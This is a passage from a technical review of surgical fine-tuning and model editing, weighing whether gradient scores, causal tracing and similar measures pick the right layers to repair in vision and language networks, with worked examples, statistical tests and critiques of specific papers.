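Tuning the right block clearly helps, but using gradients gave only part of that benefit. On CIFAR-C, tuning the best block beat tuning the whole network by 2.9 points, and Auto-RGN gained 1.5 of them. It gained 1.8 of 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip and nothing on CelebA. CIFAR-Flip is the most relevant case because it resembles a planted fault in the last layer. The images are unchanged, so the convolutions still extract suitable features and only the mapping to labels is wrong. Auto-SNR did far worse there, reaching 17.3%, presumably because it froze layers that needed to change.

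Trying every block takes four or five training runs in these networks, one per block, while Auto-RGN takes only one run. The extra runs are usually practical for small networks, so an engineer could skip the score and test the blocks directly.

These experiments also differ from diagnosing errors in two ways. The gradients came from all the new images, including the 52.6% of CIFAR-C images that the network already classified correctly, rather than from a failure set. The reported accuracy covers only the changed data, so it doesn't reflect any new errors on the original data.

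### Which layer can undo which change

To explain why the best layer varies, Lee and colleagues analyse a two-layer network with a ReLU between the layers. Its output is f(x) = vᵀReLU(Bx), where the matrix B is the first layer and the vector v is the last.

If the shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A and leaves the correct answers unchanged, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the shift exactly, because BA⁻¹ × Ax = Bx. If the shift instead multiplies every correct answer by a number t, replacing v with tv undoes it. In each case, changing only the other layer may not help.

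An example with one neuron shows why. Let f = v × ReLU(wx), with w = 2 and v = 3, so an input of 1 gives an output of 6.

- If the shift turns the input 1 into −1, the ReLU receives −2 and outputs 0. No value of v can turn 0 into 6, but setting w = −2 restores the answer.
- If the shift changes the correct answer from 6 to −6, no value of w can help, because the ReLU's output is never negative and v is positive. Setting v = −3 gives the right answer.

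Gradients may not identify the layer that could make the repair. When the input changes sign, the ReLU is inactive and both layers have a gradient of 0. When the answer changes sign, the loss ½(f + 6)² has a gradient of 12 × 3 = 36 for w and 12 × 2 = 24 for v, and the RGNs are 18 and 8. Both the gradient and the RGN rank the first layer higher, although only the last layer can produce the right answer. The first layer's gradient is large because reducing w would bring the output from 6 towards 0, which lowers the loss but cannot produce the correct output of −6.

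### Why tuning everything can lose earlier knowledge

Lee and colleagues prove that when there are few examples, tuning all of a network's layers can work less well than tuning a single layer that can repair it, even though tuning all the layers could in principle make the same repair.

Consider a linear network with three inputs and one hidden neuron:

f = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)

In the original data, x₃ is always 0, and training has set v = b₁ = b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 0. In the new data, x₃ also varies, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃. The engineer has two new examples, (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1 and (0, 0, 1) with the answer 2.

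Tuning only the first layer raises b₃ to 2 and changes nothing else, which makes the network correct for every input. Tuning both layers also raises v. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² − b₂² − b₃² constant (the conservation law from Du and colleagues), and v ends at about 1.5. b₁ falls to about 0.67, which keeps the first example right, but b₂ stays at 1 because neither example involves x₂. The network now outputs about 1.5 for (0, 1, 0), instead of the correct 1 it gave before.

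The general proof uses the same mechanism. A gradient step on the first layer changes its response only in directions that appear in the new examples, while a change to v affects every direction. In the proof, the examples cover all the new directions but are too few to cover the original ones. With enough examples, tuning the whole network would learn the right answer in both sets of directions.

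The experiments fit this explanation. On CIFAR-C, the advantage of tuning only the first block over tuning the whole network shrank as the number of new images grew, and Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to be better when data is plentiful. They also chose most of their shifts to change only one aspect of the data. A failure that involves both the features and the labels may have no single best block to tune.

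Freezing layers also prevented accuracy from collapsing when the network learned from unlabelled images. Lee and colleagues used MEMO, a method that makes a network more confident in its average prediction over altered copies of an image. When they kept the updates from one ImageNet-C image to the next, updating every layer reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. When they reset the network after each image, accuracy was slightly higher with every layer updated (47.8%) than with one block updated (46.7%).

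### Replications and failures in transformers

Lee and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The results depended on the optimiser, the version of gradient descent used for training. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, a model trained with SGD reached 95.6% after tuning only the embedding layer, which is nearest the input, and 92.3% after tuning every layer. With AdamW, the model scored 96.2% before any adaptation, 96.9% after tuning only the embedding layer, and 96.4% after tuning every layer. A poor training method can therefore make surgical fine-tuning look more valuable than it is. On satellite images, a larger transformer reached 52.9% after tuning every layer, slightly above the best result from tuning only some layers.

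The clearest replication comes from robotics. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tuned each region of a model separately and measured how far its weights moved. The weights moved farthest in the vision encoder when appearance changed, and in the language part when instructions were reworded. New objects affected both the vision encoder and the part that controls movement. For each kind of change, the region whose weights moved farthest was the same in all five models and on both benchmarks. Syed and colleagues caution that a region's weights can also move far to compensate for errors that arise elsewhere.

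They also tried to predict these adjustments from ten unlabelled observations. Gradient norms, combined in two of the models with a measure of uncertainty, ranked the regions with a median correlation of 0.82. Adding a comparison with activations from the original data raised the median to 0.91. Each ranking covers only three to six regions, so a high correlation is easier to reach than with dozens of layers.

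Tuning only the top-ranked region did not work well when several things changed at once. Syed and colleagues compared ways of allocating a fixed number of trainable parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small addition to it. For one model in simulation, the success rate was 56.1% when they concentrated the parameters in the most affected region, 62.4% when they spread them evenly, and 73.4% when they divided them in proportion to the diagnostic scores. On a real robot whose target was partly hidden, the scores showed no clear peak, and no allocation was significantly better than the others.

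*On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders* (Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues, 2023) chose which layers of a language model to tune by Fisher score, which is based on squared gradients. Tuning only those layers worked nearly as well as tuning all of them, and often better. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Where to Adapt Matters* that tuning selected layers mainly helped the model retain its earlier abilities. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, applying LoRA to either all layers or selected ones. The average mathematics score was 66.9% with selected layers and 65.8% with all layers. The score on commonsense questions, which was 59.1% before training, fell to 58.1% with selected layers and 43.8% with all layers.

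Pang and colleagues selected the layers whose outputs least resembled their inputs, which requires no labels or gradients. Across four models and two tasks, the similarity between input and output had rank correlations of −0.76 to −0.91 with the layers' Fisher scores, so it can approximate the gradient ranking with little compute. The close match also suggests that the gradient ranking has little to do with what the model gets wrong, since the similarity measure never uses the correct answers.

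Partial tuning can also fail. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) is about networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Tuning only the normalisation layers and the output layer, 0.05% of the weights, was worse than training a new network from scratch in three of four settings and no better in the fourth.

Later papers use the terms more loosely. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses RGN and SNR to choose which layer's activations to feed into a detector of false statements. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) calls its training surgical but doesn't locate any weights to change.

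### Planted faults in language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, planted errors in known layers by making models memorise wrong labels there. They trained four 12-layer transformers on two tasks at once. Training on one task could update every layer, while training on the other, in which 15% of the training labels were wrong, could update only two neighbouring layers. They then computed the gradient that would make the model forget the wrong labels and ranked the layers by the size of the gradient in each.

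The top-ranked layer was one of the two faulty layers in just over 60% of cases. Guessing would succeed in one case in six, so the gradients were informative, but they were still often wrong. For Pythia, one of the four models, they were barely better than guessing. None of the adjustments to the scores that Dankers and Titov considered helped, including normalising by the gradients on correctly labelled examples, so even a comparison with correct examples may miss the fault.

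Two slower methods nearly always located the fault. One swapped layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels, and the other reset layers and retrained them on clean data. Dankers and Titov point out that the experiment favours both methods because they change whole layers, as the planted fault did.

Finding the right layers doesn't guarantee a repair. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, damaged two MLP layers in each of five small language models by adding a rank-one change to their weights. One repair method, which searched for unusual patterns in the weights, selected the two damaged layers in Pythia but evidently removed the wrong part of their weights, leaving accuracy at 0%. Another, which used the model's activations to decide what to remove, restored accuracy to 66.1%, compared with 70.3% before the damage.

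A repair can also succeed without undoing any of the damage, as in the two-layer network. In Aluguvelly (2026), *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, the faults included rescaled rows in the matrix that connects a model's vision and language parts. Fine-tuning this matrix raised accuracy by an average of 36.5 points across six damaged models, but brought the weights no closer to their original values. A coding agent with a hint about the fault raised accuracy by only 19.7 points, but its edits reduced the distance to the original weights by 84%.

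Planted faults can leave traces that natural ones would not. The original weights in Aluguvelly's models had 16-bit precision, but computing the damage in 32-bit arithmetic gave many damaged weights extra digits. Without any hint, the agent used these digits to find the damage in one model and raised its accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%. After Aluguvelly rounded the digits away, the damaged model still gave the same answers to every test question, but the agent's repairs left accuracy at 38.8%. Gradients depend much less on such digits, because rounding barely changes the network's function. But RGN has a related weakness: any damage that changes the size of a layer's weights also changes the score directly.

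Natural errors may be less localised than planted faults. Dankers and Titov also let their models memorise wrong labels with every layer free to change. For most combinations of model and task, replacing or retraining even the most important single layer made the model forget less than 15% of those labels. In the two tasks they examined most closely, removing all of the labels required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers.

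## Testing the chosen layers against every other choice

Ordinary errors have no planted fault to check a layer ranking against. In a small network, a researcher can instead retrain every combination of layers and see whether the recommended one performs best. Pasichnyk did this for ResNet-18, and the result overturned a claim in the previous version of the same paper.

Most of that paper concerns momentum, the share of each gradient descent step that carries over into the next. Pasichnyk sets it with the formula μ = 1 − 2√α, where α is the learning rate. Over five training runs, the network reached 90% accuracy 2.34 times as fast as with the usual constant momentum of 0.9, but finished with accuracy 0.46 percentage points lower. Switching to constant momentum once the network reached 90% removed nearly all of that difference. These findings don't depend on the layer experiments, although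 the corrections described below use the same formula.

### The claim in version 2

Version 2 of the paper ranked the seven layer groups by their gradient norms on the 452 CIFAR-10 test images the network got wrong.

| Layer group | Gradient norm on errors | Share of the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| layer3 | 10.56 | 18.8% |
| conv1 | 9.14 | 0.02% |
| layer2 | 8.58 | 4.7% |
| layer1 | 7.43 | 1.3% |
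| layer4 | 7.38 | 75.1% |
| bn1 | 4.99 | 0.001% |
| fc | 0.86 | 0.05% |

Pasichnyk called the groups with gradient norms above the median "problem" layers. Three of the seven groups would be above the median however even the norms were, and here they were fairly even. The top three norms made up 58% of the total, compared with 43% if all seven had been equal.

Retraining layer3, conv1 and layer2 for 30 epochs, with everything else frozen, fixed 55 errors and introduced 49 new ones. Accuracy rose from 95.48% to 95.54%. Version 2 also linked common confusions to layers and visual causes. For example, it linked cats mistaken for dogs to layer3 and furry texture, and deer mistaken for dogs to conv1 and brown texture. Retraining the three layer groups together could not test such specific explanations.

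The training log gives two more reasons for caution. The net number of errors fixed was +4 after the first epoch, −16 after the tenth, 0 after the twentieth and +6 at the end, so a run stopped after ten epochs would have looked like a failure. The retraining loss was only 0.0018 in the first epoch, whereas a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69 because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. The network was therefore probably retrained on the ordinary training set, which it already fitted almost perfectly. If so, the failing images influenced which layers changed but not how they changed.

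### Could the gain be chance?

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same images. It ignores every image that both get right or both get wrong, and uses only those whose result changed, which here is 55 + 49 = 104. If the correction made no real difference to accuracy, each of these images would be as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like the toss of a coin. With b errors fixed and c new errors, the statistic is

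(b − c)² / (b + c)

For 55 and 49, this is 36 / 104, or about 0.35. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 56% of the time, so the net gain of six is no evidence of an improvement.

Pasichnyk doesn't report this test, but the published counts are enough to compute it for the other corrections too. Some of these corrections retrained layers selected with iKFAD, a training method from other researchers that gives each weight its own friction. The top three layer groups by accumulated friction were bn1, layer3 and layer2. The last row shows the gradient method applied to a network trained with Adam.

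| What was retrained | Errors fixed | New errors | Net | McNemar statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three groups by gradient, first experiment | 55 | 49 | +6 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Top three groups by gradient, second experiment | 62 | 55 | +7 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Top three groups by friction | 62 | 40 | +22 | 4.75 | 0.03 |
| Top 30% of single weights by friction | 42 | 59 | −17 | 2.86 | 0.09 |
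| Top 15% of single weights by friction | 46 | 56 | −10 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Top three groups by gradient, Adam network | 146 | 148 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Only the friction-based choice of layers has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. It was the best of six results, and six independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 16% of the time even if none of the corrections had any effect. When Pasichnyk re-ran the same three groups for version 3, the net gain fell from 22 to 9.

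The drop also illustrates a limit of McNemar's test, which accounts for chance in which images are in the test set but not for chance in training. A different order of training images or a small numerical difference can change how a network classifies borderline images. CIFAR-10 errors seem to include many such images. A network trained from the start with the other momentum schedule correctly classified 172 of the images the original network got wrong, though its training wasn't aimed at correcting them.

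A larger test set would help with the first kind of luck. If the proportions stayed the same, a net gain of 6 per 10,000 images would reach p = 0.05 only with about 110,000 test images, eleven times as many as in CIFAR-10's test set.

### All 35 combinations

Correcting other layers might work as well, so even a reliable gain would not show that the layers with the largest gradients were a good choice. Version 3 applied the same correction to all 35 possible combinations of three of the seven layer groups, each time starting from the same trained network with 453 errors. The best combination had a net result of +18 and the worst −20. The combination with the largest gradients ranked 11th, with +7.

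The significance test for this result needs no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. If the gradients contained no information about which layers to retrain, the selected triple would be equally likely to finish in any of the 35 places. The probability of finishing 11th or better is then

p = 11 / 35 ≈ 0.31

Pasichnyk concludes that the selection was no better than random, and withdraws the claim from version 2.

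However, this test is coarse. First place gives p = 1/35, or about 0.03, and second place gives 2/35, or about 0.06, so only first place could have been significant. A rule that usually picked one of the five best triples would be useful to an engineer but would still fail this test most of the time. The result is strong evidence against the claim that gradients find the best layers to retrain, but only weak evidence against the claim that they have a modest advantage over chance.

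The paper's averages give a rough estimate of how large that advantage could be. The 15 triples that include layer3 averaged +6.2 and the 20 without it averaged −1.4, so the average over all 35 was about +1.9. The selected triple beat that overall average by about five images out of 10,000. But it beat the average triple containing layer3 by less than one image, so choosing conv1 and layer2 to go with layer3 added almost nothing.

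Pasichnyk blames the earlier mistake on a comparison with only a handful of random picks. With ten triples above the selected one and 24 below, the chance that three random picks all score lower is

(24/34) × (23/33) × (22/32) ≈ 0.34

So a researcher who compared this mediocre triple with three random ones would have about a one in three chance of seeing it beat all three.

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had already evaluated all combinations of modules, in retraining experiments that included ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, to find which parts make a network vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to an image. However, Pasichnyk knows of no earlier work on surgical fine-tuning that compared a selection rule with every alternative.

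### Which layers to leave alone

According to Pasichnyk, the ranking still provides two weaker signals. Triples that include the top-ranked group, layer3, have an advantage, and the bottom of the ranking reliably predicts the most harmful corrections, with net results between −13 and −20. On this view, gradients on errors help avoid harmful corrections, even though they can't pick the best layers to repair.

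Layer3's advantage averages 7.6 images, which is large compared with the other effects in this experiment. But the 35 results are not independent, since they all come from the same seven groups. Even if layer3 is the most helpful group, a random ranking would put it first one time in seven, so one network with seven groups can't provide strong evidence for a rule about rankings.

The harm-avoidance claim has a more serious problem, because bn1 ranked sixth of the seven groups yet appears in all three of the best triples. An engineer who followed the advice to leave the lowest-ranked groups alone would have ruled out all three. The second-best triple was bn1, layer3 and layer4, which ranked sixth, first and fifth. So a low rank did not reliably predict harm, although some combinations of low-ranked groups did badly.

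The presence of bn1 in all of the top three triples doesn't show that it is a good group to retrain. Each group belongs to 15 of the 35 triples, so the chance that any particular group would appear in all of the top three is about 7%. With seven groups, it is not very surprising that one of them does. Pasichnyk suggests that retraining bn1 is less risky than retraining conv1, because batch normalisation only scales and shifts. With just 128 trainable numbers, bn1 may also contribute so little that a triple containing it behaves much like a pair.

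The ranking of bn1 also depends on whether the score adjusts for the number of weights in a group. If each norm covers all the weights in a group, dividing it by the square root of their number gives the size of a typical derivative. That moves bn1 from sixth place to first and layer3 from first to sixth. Neither version is the correct one, but advice to avoid the bottom of the ranking would count against bn1 without the adjustment and against layer3 with it.

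To test harm avoidance properly, a researcher would need to name the layers to avoid before retraining anything, then check that prediction on several new networks. Here, the pattern was found in the same 35 results that are used as evidence for it.

### The same top three under SGD and Adam

Version 2 presented a different result as its central finding. Pasichnyk trained a second ResNet-18 with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. This network made 647 errors, compared with 453 for the SGD network. Ranking the layers by their gradients on each network's own errors still put conv1, layer2 and layer3 in the top three for both networks, though in a different order. Pasichnyk took this to mean that the method detects bottlenecks in the architecture that cause errors whatever the optimiser.

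Two random rankings would agree on the top three once in 35 times, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the match. But the networks share an architecture and a set of training images, which could produce the same ranking even if the networks had no fault in common.

Quélennec and colleagues found that their rankings of image-network layers barely changed between tasks, so they choose layers before seeing the task. Their training method selects a fixed set of layers based on the architecture, then updates randomly chosen channels within them, drawing new ones every epoch. The channels with the largest gradients, however, did vary with the data. If the same is true of errors, almost any failure set could produce the same ranking of whole layers, and the differences between failures would be found within the layers.

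Pasichnyk accepts part of this point by calling the ranking a measure of an architectural property. But if the architecture fixes the ranking, an engineer can't use it to find what went wrong in a particular network. The paper lacks a ranking on correctly classified images, which would show whether the agreement between the optimisers is related to errors.

The agreement also did not lead to a useful repair. Retraining the three groups in the Adam network left it with two more errors than before and changed the result for 294 images, nearly three times as many as in the SGD network. Pasichnyk attributes this to correction settings that had not been adapted to Adam. That may be right, but there is still no successful correction to support the shared ranking.

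### Missing comparisons

The most important missing comparison is a run that retrains all seven groups for the same 30 epochs, with the same learning rate and momentum. The experiment only compares choices of three groups with each other. The corrections also used a different momentum schedule from the original training, so any gain could come from 30 more epochs under new settings, regardless of which layers were retrained. In Lee and colleagues' tests with planted noise, retraining all the layers often worked nearly as well as retraining the best single block.

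The sizes of the groups make this omission more serious. The second-ranked triple, bn1, layer3 and layer4, contains 94% of the network's weights because it includes both layer3 and layer4, while the triple chosen using gradients contains 24%. Retraining the second-ranked triple is close to retraining the whole network, so its high rank gives some reason to think that full fine-tuning would have done well too.

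Pasichnyk also used the same test images to rank the layers and to score the corrections, so no held-out failures remained. Any bias this adds to the comparison probably favours the selected triple, because its layers were the most sensitive to those particular errors, but it still came 11th. The reuse matters more for the best triple, whose score of +18 is the highest of 35 noisy results on one set of images. That score would probably be lower on new images, much as +22 fell to +9.

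All 35 corrections started from a single trained network, with one architecture and one dataset of small images. Even +18 is a gain of only 0.18 percentage points, and Pasichnyk describes surgical repair at this scale as "a measurement instrument, not yet a practical technique". Triples a few images apart could easily swap places in a second run. First and 11th place differed by only 11 images, and the friction-based triple's result changed by 13 when it was rerun.

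CIFAR-10 may be a poor test of layer selection, because a network that already classifies nearly every image correctly has little room to improve with a better choice of layers. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained about a fifth of the layers of a small vision transformer at a time, and compared its method of choosing them with a random choice. The random choice reached 97.93% on CIFAR-10, 0.19 points below the paper's method. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it reached 86.19%, 1.64 points below.

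### When there are too many combinations to test

Testing every choice of layers is impractical for larger models, because there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 layers out of 32. In most of the language models that *Aletheia* covers, the half of the layers with the largest gradient norms accounts for more than 80% of the total. Gradient norm is more concentrated in those models than in ResNet-18, but that still doesn't show that training those layers works better than training a different half.

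A random sample of combinations can stand in for the full set. The researcher fixes the selection rule, the number of layers and the training settings in advance, draws m random sets of layers, and trains the selected set and all the random sets in the same way. If k of the random sets do at least as well as the selected one, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

The added ones count the selected set as one of the possible draws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, for a similar test, that without them p would be 0 whenever no random draw reached the observed result, which a finite sample can never justify. The formula also determines how many random sets are needed, since p can't fall below 1/6 with five sets but can reach 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99.

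Those runs may take more compute than the correction would ever save, but a smaller sample still helps estimate the size of the advantage. When few rearrangements are possible, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* relies mainly on a minimum effect size set in advance and treats the permutation test as supporting evidence. For layer selection, the minimum could be how many more net errors the chosen layers must fix on held-out data than the average random set does.

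Each random set should have the same number of layers as the selected set and about as many weights. In ResNet-18, a set of three layers can have from about 7,000 weights (conv1, bn1 and fc) to 11 million (layer2, layer3 and layer4), so an unmatched comparison partly measures the effect of retraining more weights. The blocks of a language model are usually the same size, so they are easy to match. Pang and colleagues found that their selected layers did better than the same number of random ones. They also fine-tuned each layer of Llama-3.2-1B separately. This takes only one run per layer and can help find harmful layers, but it doesn't show how layers will behave in combination.

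Comparing the selected layers with random sets tests whether they are good layers to train, but not whether the failures influenced the selection. To test that, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) randomly swaps the labels within matched pairs of inputs, then repeats its whole selection procedure with the same thresholds and budget. It did this 99 times and obtained an adjusted p of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials.

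A researcher could test the layer selection by pairing each misclassified image with a correctly classified one of the same class, swapping the two in a random half of the pairs, and ranking the layers again. This requires only backpropagation, not retraining, so it can be repeated hundreds of times. If the shuffled sets keep producing the same top three layers, the ranking doesn't depend on which images the network got wrong.

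The comparison should also include fixed alternatives, such as training every layer with the same settings, or always training the layers that worked best in other networks of the same design. A gradient ranking that selects the same layers every time could consistently beat random sets just because those layers are good ones to train. An engineer could then train those layers without computing the ranking.

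## Choosing where to intervene in a language model

In most experiments that checked, the layers of a language model that carried a fact or an error were not reliably the best ones to change. The evidence is more divided on removing memorised data. Researchers who want to change a fact, such as the city a model gives for the Space Needle, have usually looked for the layers that store it and then edited those layers, and several editing methods rely on this approach.

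### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues, who adapted rank-one editing to language models, chose which layer to edit with causal tracing. This is a form of activation patching in which the failing run comes from adding noise to the prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activations at every token and layer. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
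2. Add random noise to the vectors that encode the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the activation at one token and layer with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the probability of "Seattle" in the noisy run from its new probability. The difference is the tracing effect for that token and layer.
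5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every token and layer.

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of the probability lost to the noise, a fractional effect of 0.5. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues usually restored five, so their score for layer 10 measures the effect of restoring layers 8 to 12 together.

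Averaged over many facts, the effects in MLP layers were largest fairly early in the network, so Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes layer 6 of the 28 layers in the language model GPT-J by default. Individual facts vary widely, however. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many had their largest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits to layers 4 to 9 generally worked anyway, which raised the question of whether their success was related to the tracing results at all.

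### Tracing and editing success

To find out, Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit each fact in nine different layers, one at a time. Each edit tried to replace the true answer with a false one. The rewrite score measures success as a share of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

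Larger tracing effects generally did not go with higher rewrite scores, as they should if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between the two was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most layers. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

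The choice of layer mattered less than the 94.7% figure suggests. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation presumably came from edits to the last layer. Because scores in the other layers were all high, there was also little variation there for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues provide better evidence from a broader set of experiments, which added other editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, a task that closely resembles tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer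 worked better than following the tracing results. The findings also held for a second model, a second dataset and a tracing method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. All the tests used short factual prompts in English and models with at most six billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In a simplified case, layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle" in the residual stream. An edit that makes layer 6 add 8 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer to "Paris", even though layers 16 to 20 still add a total of 5 to the score for "Seattle".

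They point out a difficulty with this hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layers are not interchangeable, and it should matter where information enters the residual stream. The hypothesis does fit the earlier two-layer network, where the healthy layer could fully compensate for damage to the other.

### Choosing a token and a type of layer

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of MLP activations at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Space Needle". ROME works better on average when it uses that token than when it uses another. Tracing can therefore help an engineer decide where in the prompt an edit should take effect, even if it can't identify the best layer.

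This defence uses averages. Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison, like the one they made for layers, would be stronger evidence that tracing predicts the best token.

Tracing is weaker evidence for which type of layer to edit. It narrowed the options, but both MLP and attention layers can have large tracing effects, and it took separate editing experiments to show that MLP weights were better to change.

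### Edits at random locations

A successful edit may not confirm that the edited location matters. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a method for making a language model more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to tell truthful answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 of 1,024 heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifts their activations toward truthful answers.

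With these simple shifts, the selected heads outperformed 16 sets of random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). From this comparison alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that the selected heads control truthfulness.

However, the method calculated the shifts from the same activations that it used to select the heads. A head with an inaccurate classifier would therefore tend to get a poor shift, even if a better edit to that head might have worked. To address this, Wang and Veitch used pairs of true and false answers to train the best small edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads then worked about as well as making edits in every layer, but editing random heads often worked just as well.

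They also trained a separate edit for each of 24 random heads. Five of these edits worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five heads had an accurate classifier. If about one head in five is enough on its own, a random set of 16 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one, which would explain why the random sets did so well.

Comparing selected layers with random ones can mislead if the correction method is weak or favours the selected layers, because their advantage may disappear when the engineer trains each alternative properly. The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may influence how the model rates given answers more than what it writes.

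### Repairing errors caused by typos

Most of these edits replaced correct facts with false ones. Labiosa and colleagues instead studied errors caused by typos, scanning mistakes, extra spaces, wrong capitals, speech-like spellings or homophones in the prompt. They compared where in the model these inputs cause disturbances, where patching restores the answer and where training can repair the error, mainly using GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems.

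Sensitivity, which measures the disturbance, followed two patterns. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the disturbance was large in early layers, and 21 to 60% of it had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth. This growth was stronger in larger models. Between the first and last thirds of Qwen2.5's layers, the average disturbance grew by a factor of 1.6 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 4.1 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

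For the causal measure, Labiosa and colleagues patched one layer at a time and counted how many failed problems the model then solved. They first checked the procedure by patching every layer at once, which should restore nearly all the correct answers. This restored 100% in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3, but no more than 67% in the other three models, so they relied only on results from the first two. In both, patching worked best in roughly the first eight layers.

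Sensitivity and patching ranked the layers in roughly opposite orders in these two models, with rank correlations of −0.88 for Phi-3.5 and −0.72 for Llama-3. But neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. Patching may also favour early layers by design, because restoring an early activation corrects the input to all the layers after it.

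Labiosa and colleagues measured repair by training small LoRA adapters in windows of about five layers, using altered problems with correct solutions. The table gives the resulting percentage-point change in accuracy on altered problems for the three models with usable results.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
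| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters produced an improvement only in the late layers, by at most 1.1 points. The early layers where patching worked best were poor places for an adapter, but they weren't the worst. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, while the worst adapter was in layers 10 to 14. When Labiosa and colleagues retrained the adapters and added the missing window for Llama-3, layers 10 to 14 were the worst there too, at −12.2 points. These results don't quite support their description of the layers that patching identifies as the most damaging sites. Across all layers, the correlation between patching and repair was +0.48 for Phi-3.5 and −0.64 for Llama-3, and neither was statistically significant.

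They attribute the damage to an adapter's effect on later layers. An early adapter changes the input to every layer after it, even on clean text that the model already handled well. In their measurements, early adapters did disturb later activations most in total, partly because the total covers more layers. But adapters in layers 0 to 4 did much less harm than those in the middle layers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

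The training itself may have been the main problem. Adapters in every layer also lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 to 14.1 points, which suggests that the training harmed the models regardless of which layers it changed. In Mistral, every window lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, while the one window that Labiosa and colleagues retrained at a lower rate showed almost no change (+0.13 points). The table may therefore show only where poor training does the least damage, so it may not identify the layers where better training could repair the errors.

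Before training the Qwen adapters, Labiosa and colleagues used gradient norms and a measure of the weights' effective rank to predict the best window of layers. They predicted layers 8 to 11, which turned out to be the worst. They had based their rule on three other models, and gradient norm correlated positively with repair in one of them and negatively in the other two. The gradients came from clean problems instead of failures, so the result is evidence against a general rule about gradient norms, but not against scores computed from a failure set.

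An earlier version of their experiment had suggested the opposite. With answers limited to 100 tokens, an adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 improved accuracy by 7.3 points, but with a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered it by 3.5 points. Under the shorter limit, longer answers were cut off and counted as empty, which favoured adapters that made the model write less.

### Layer Gradient Analysis

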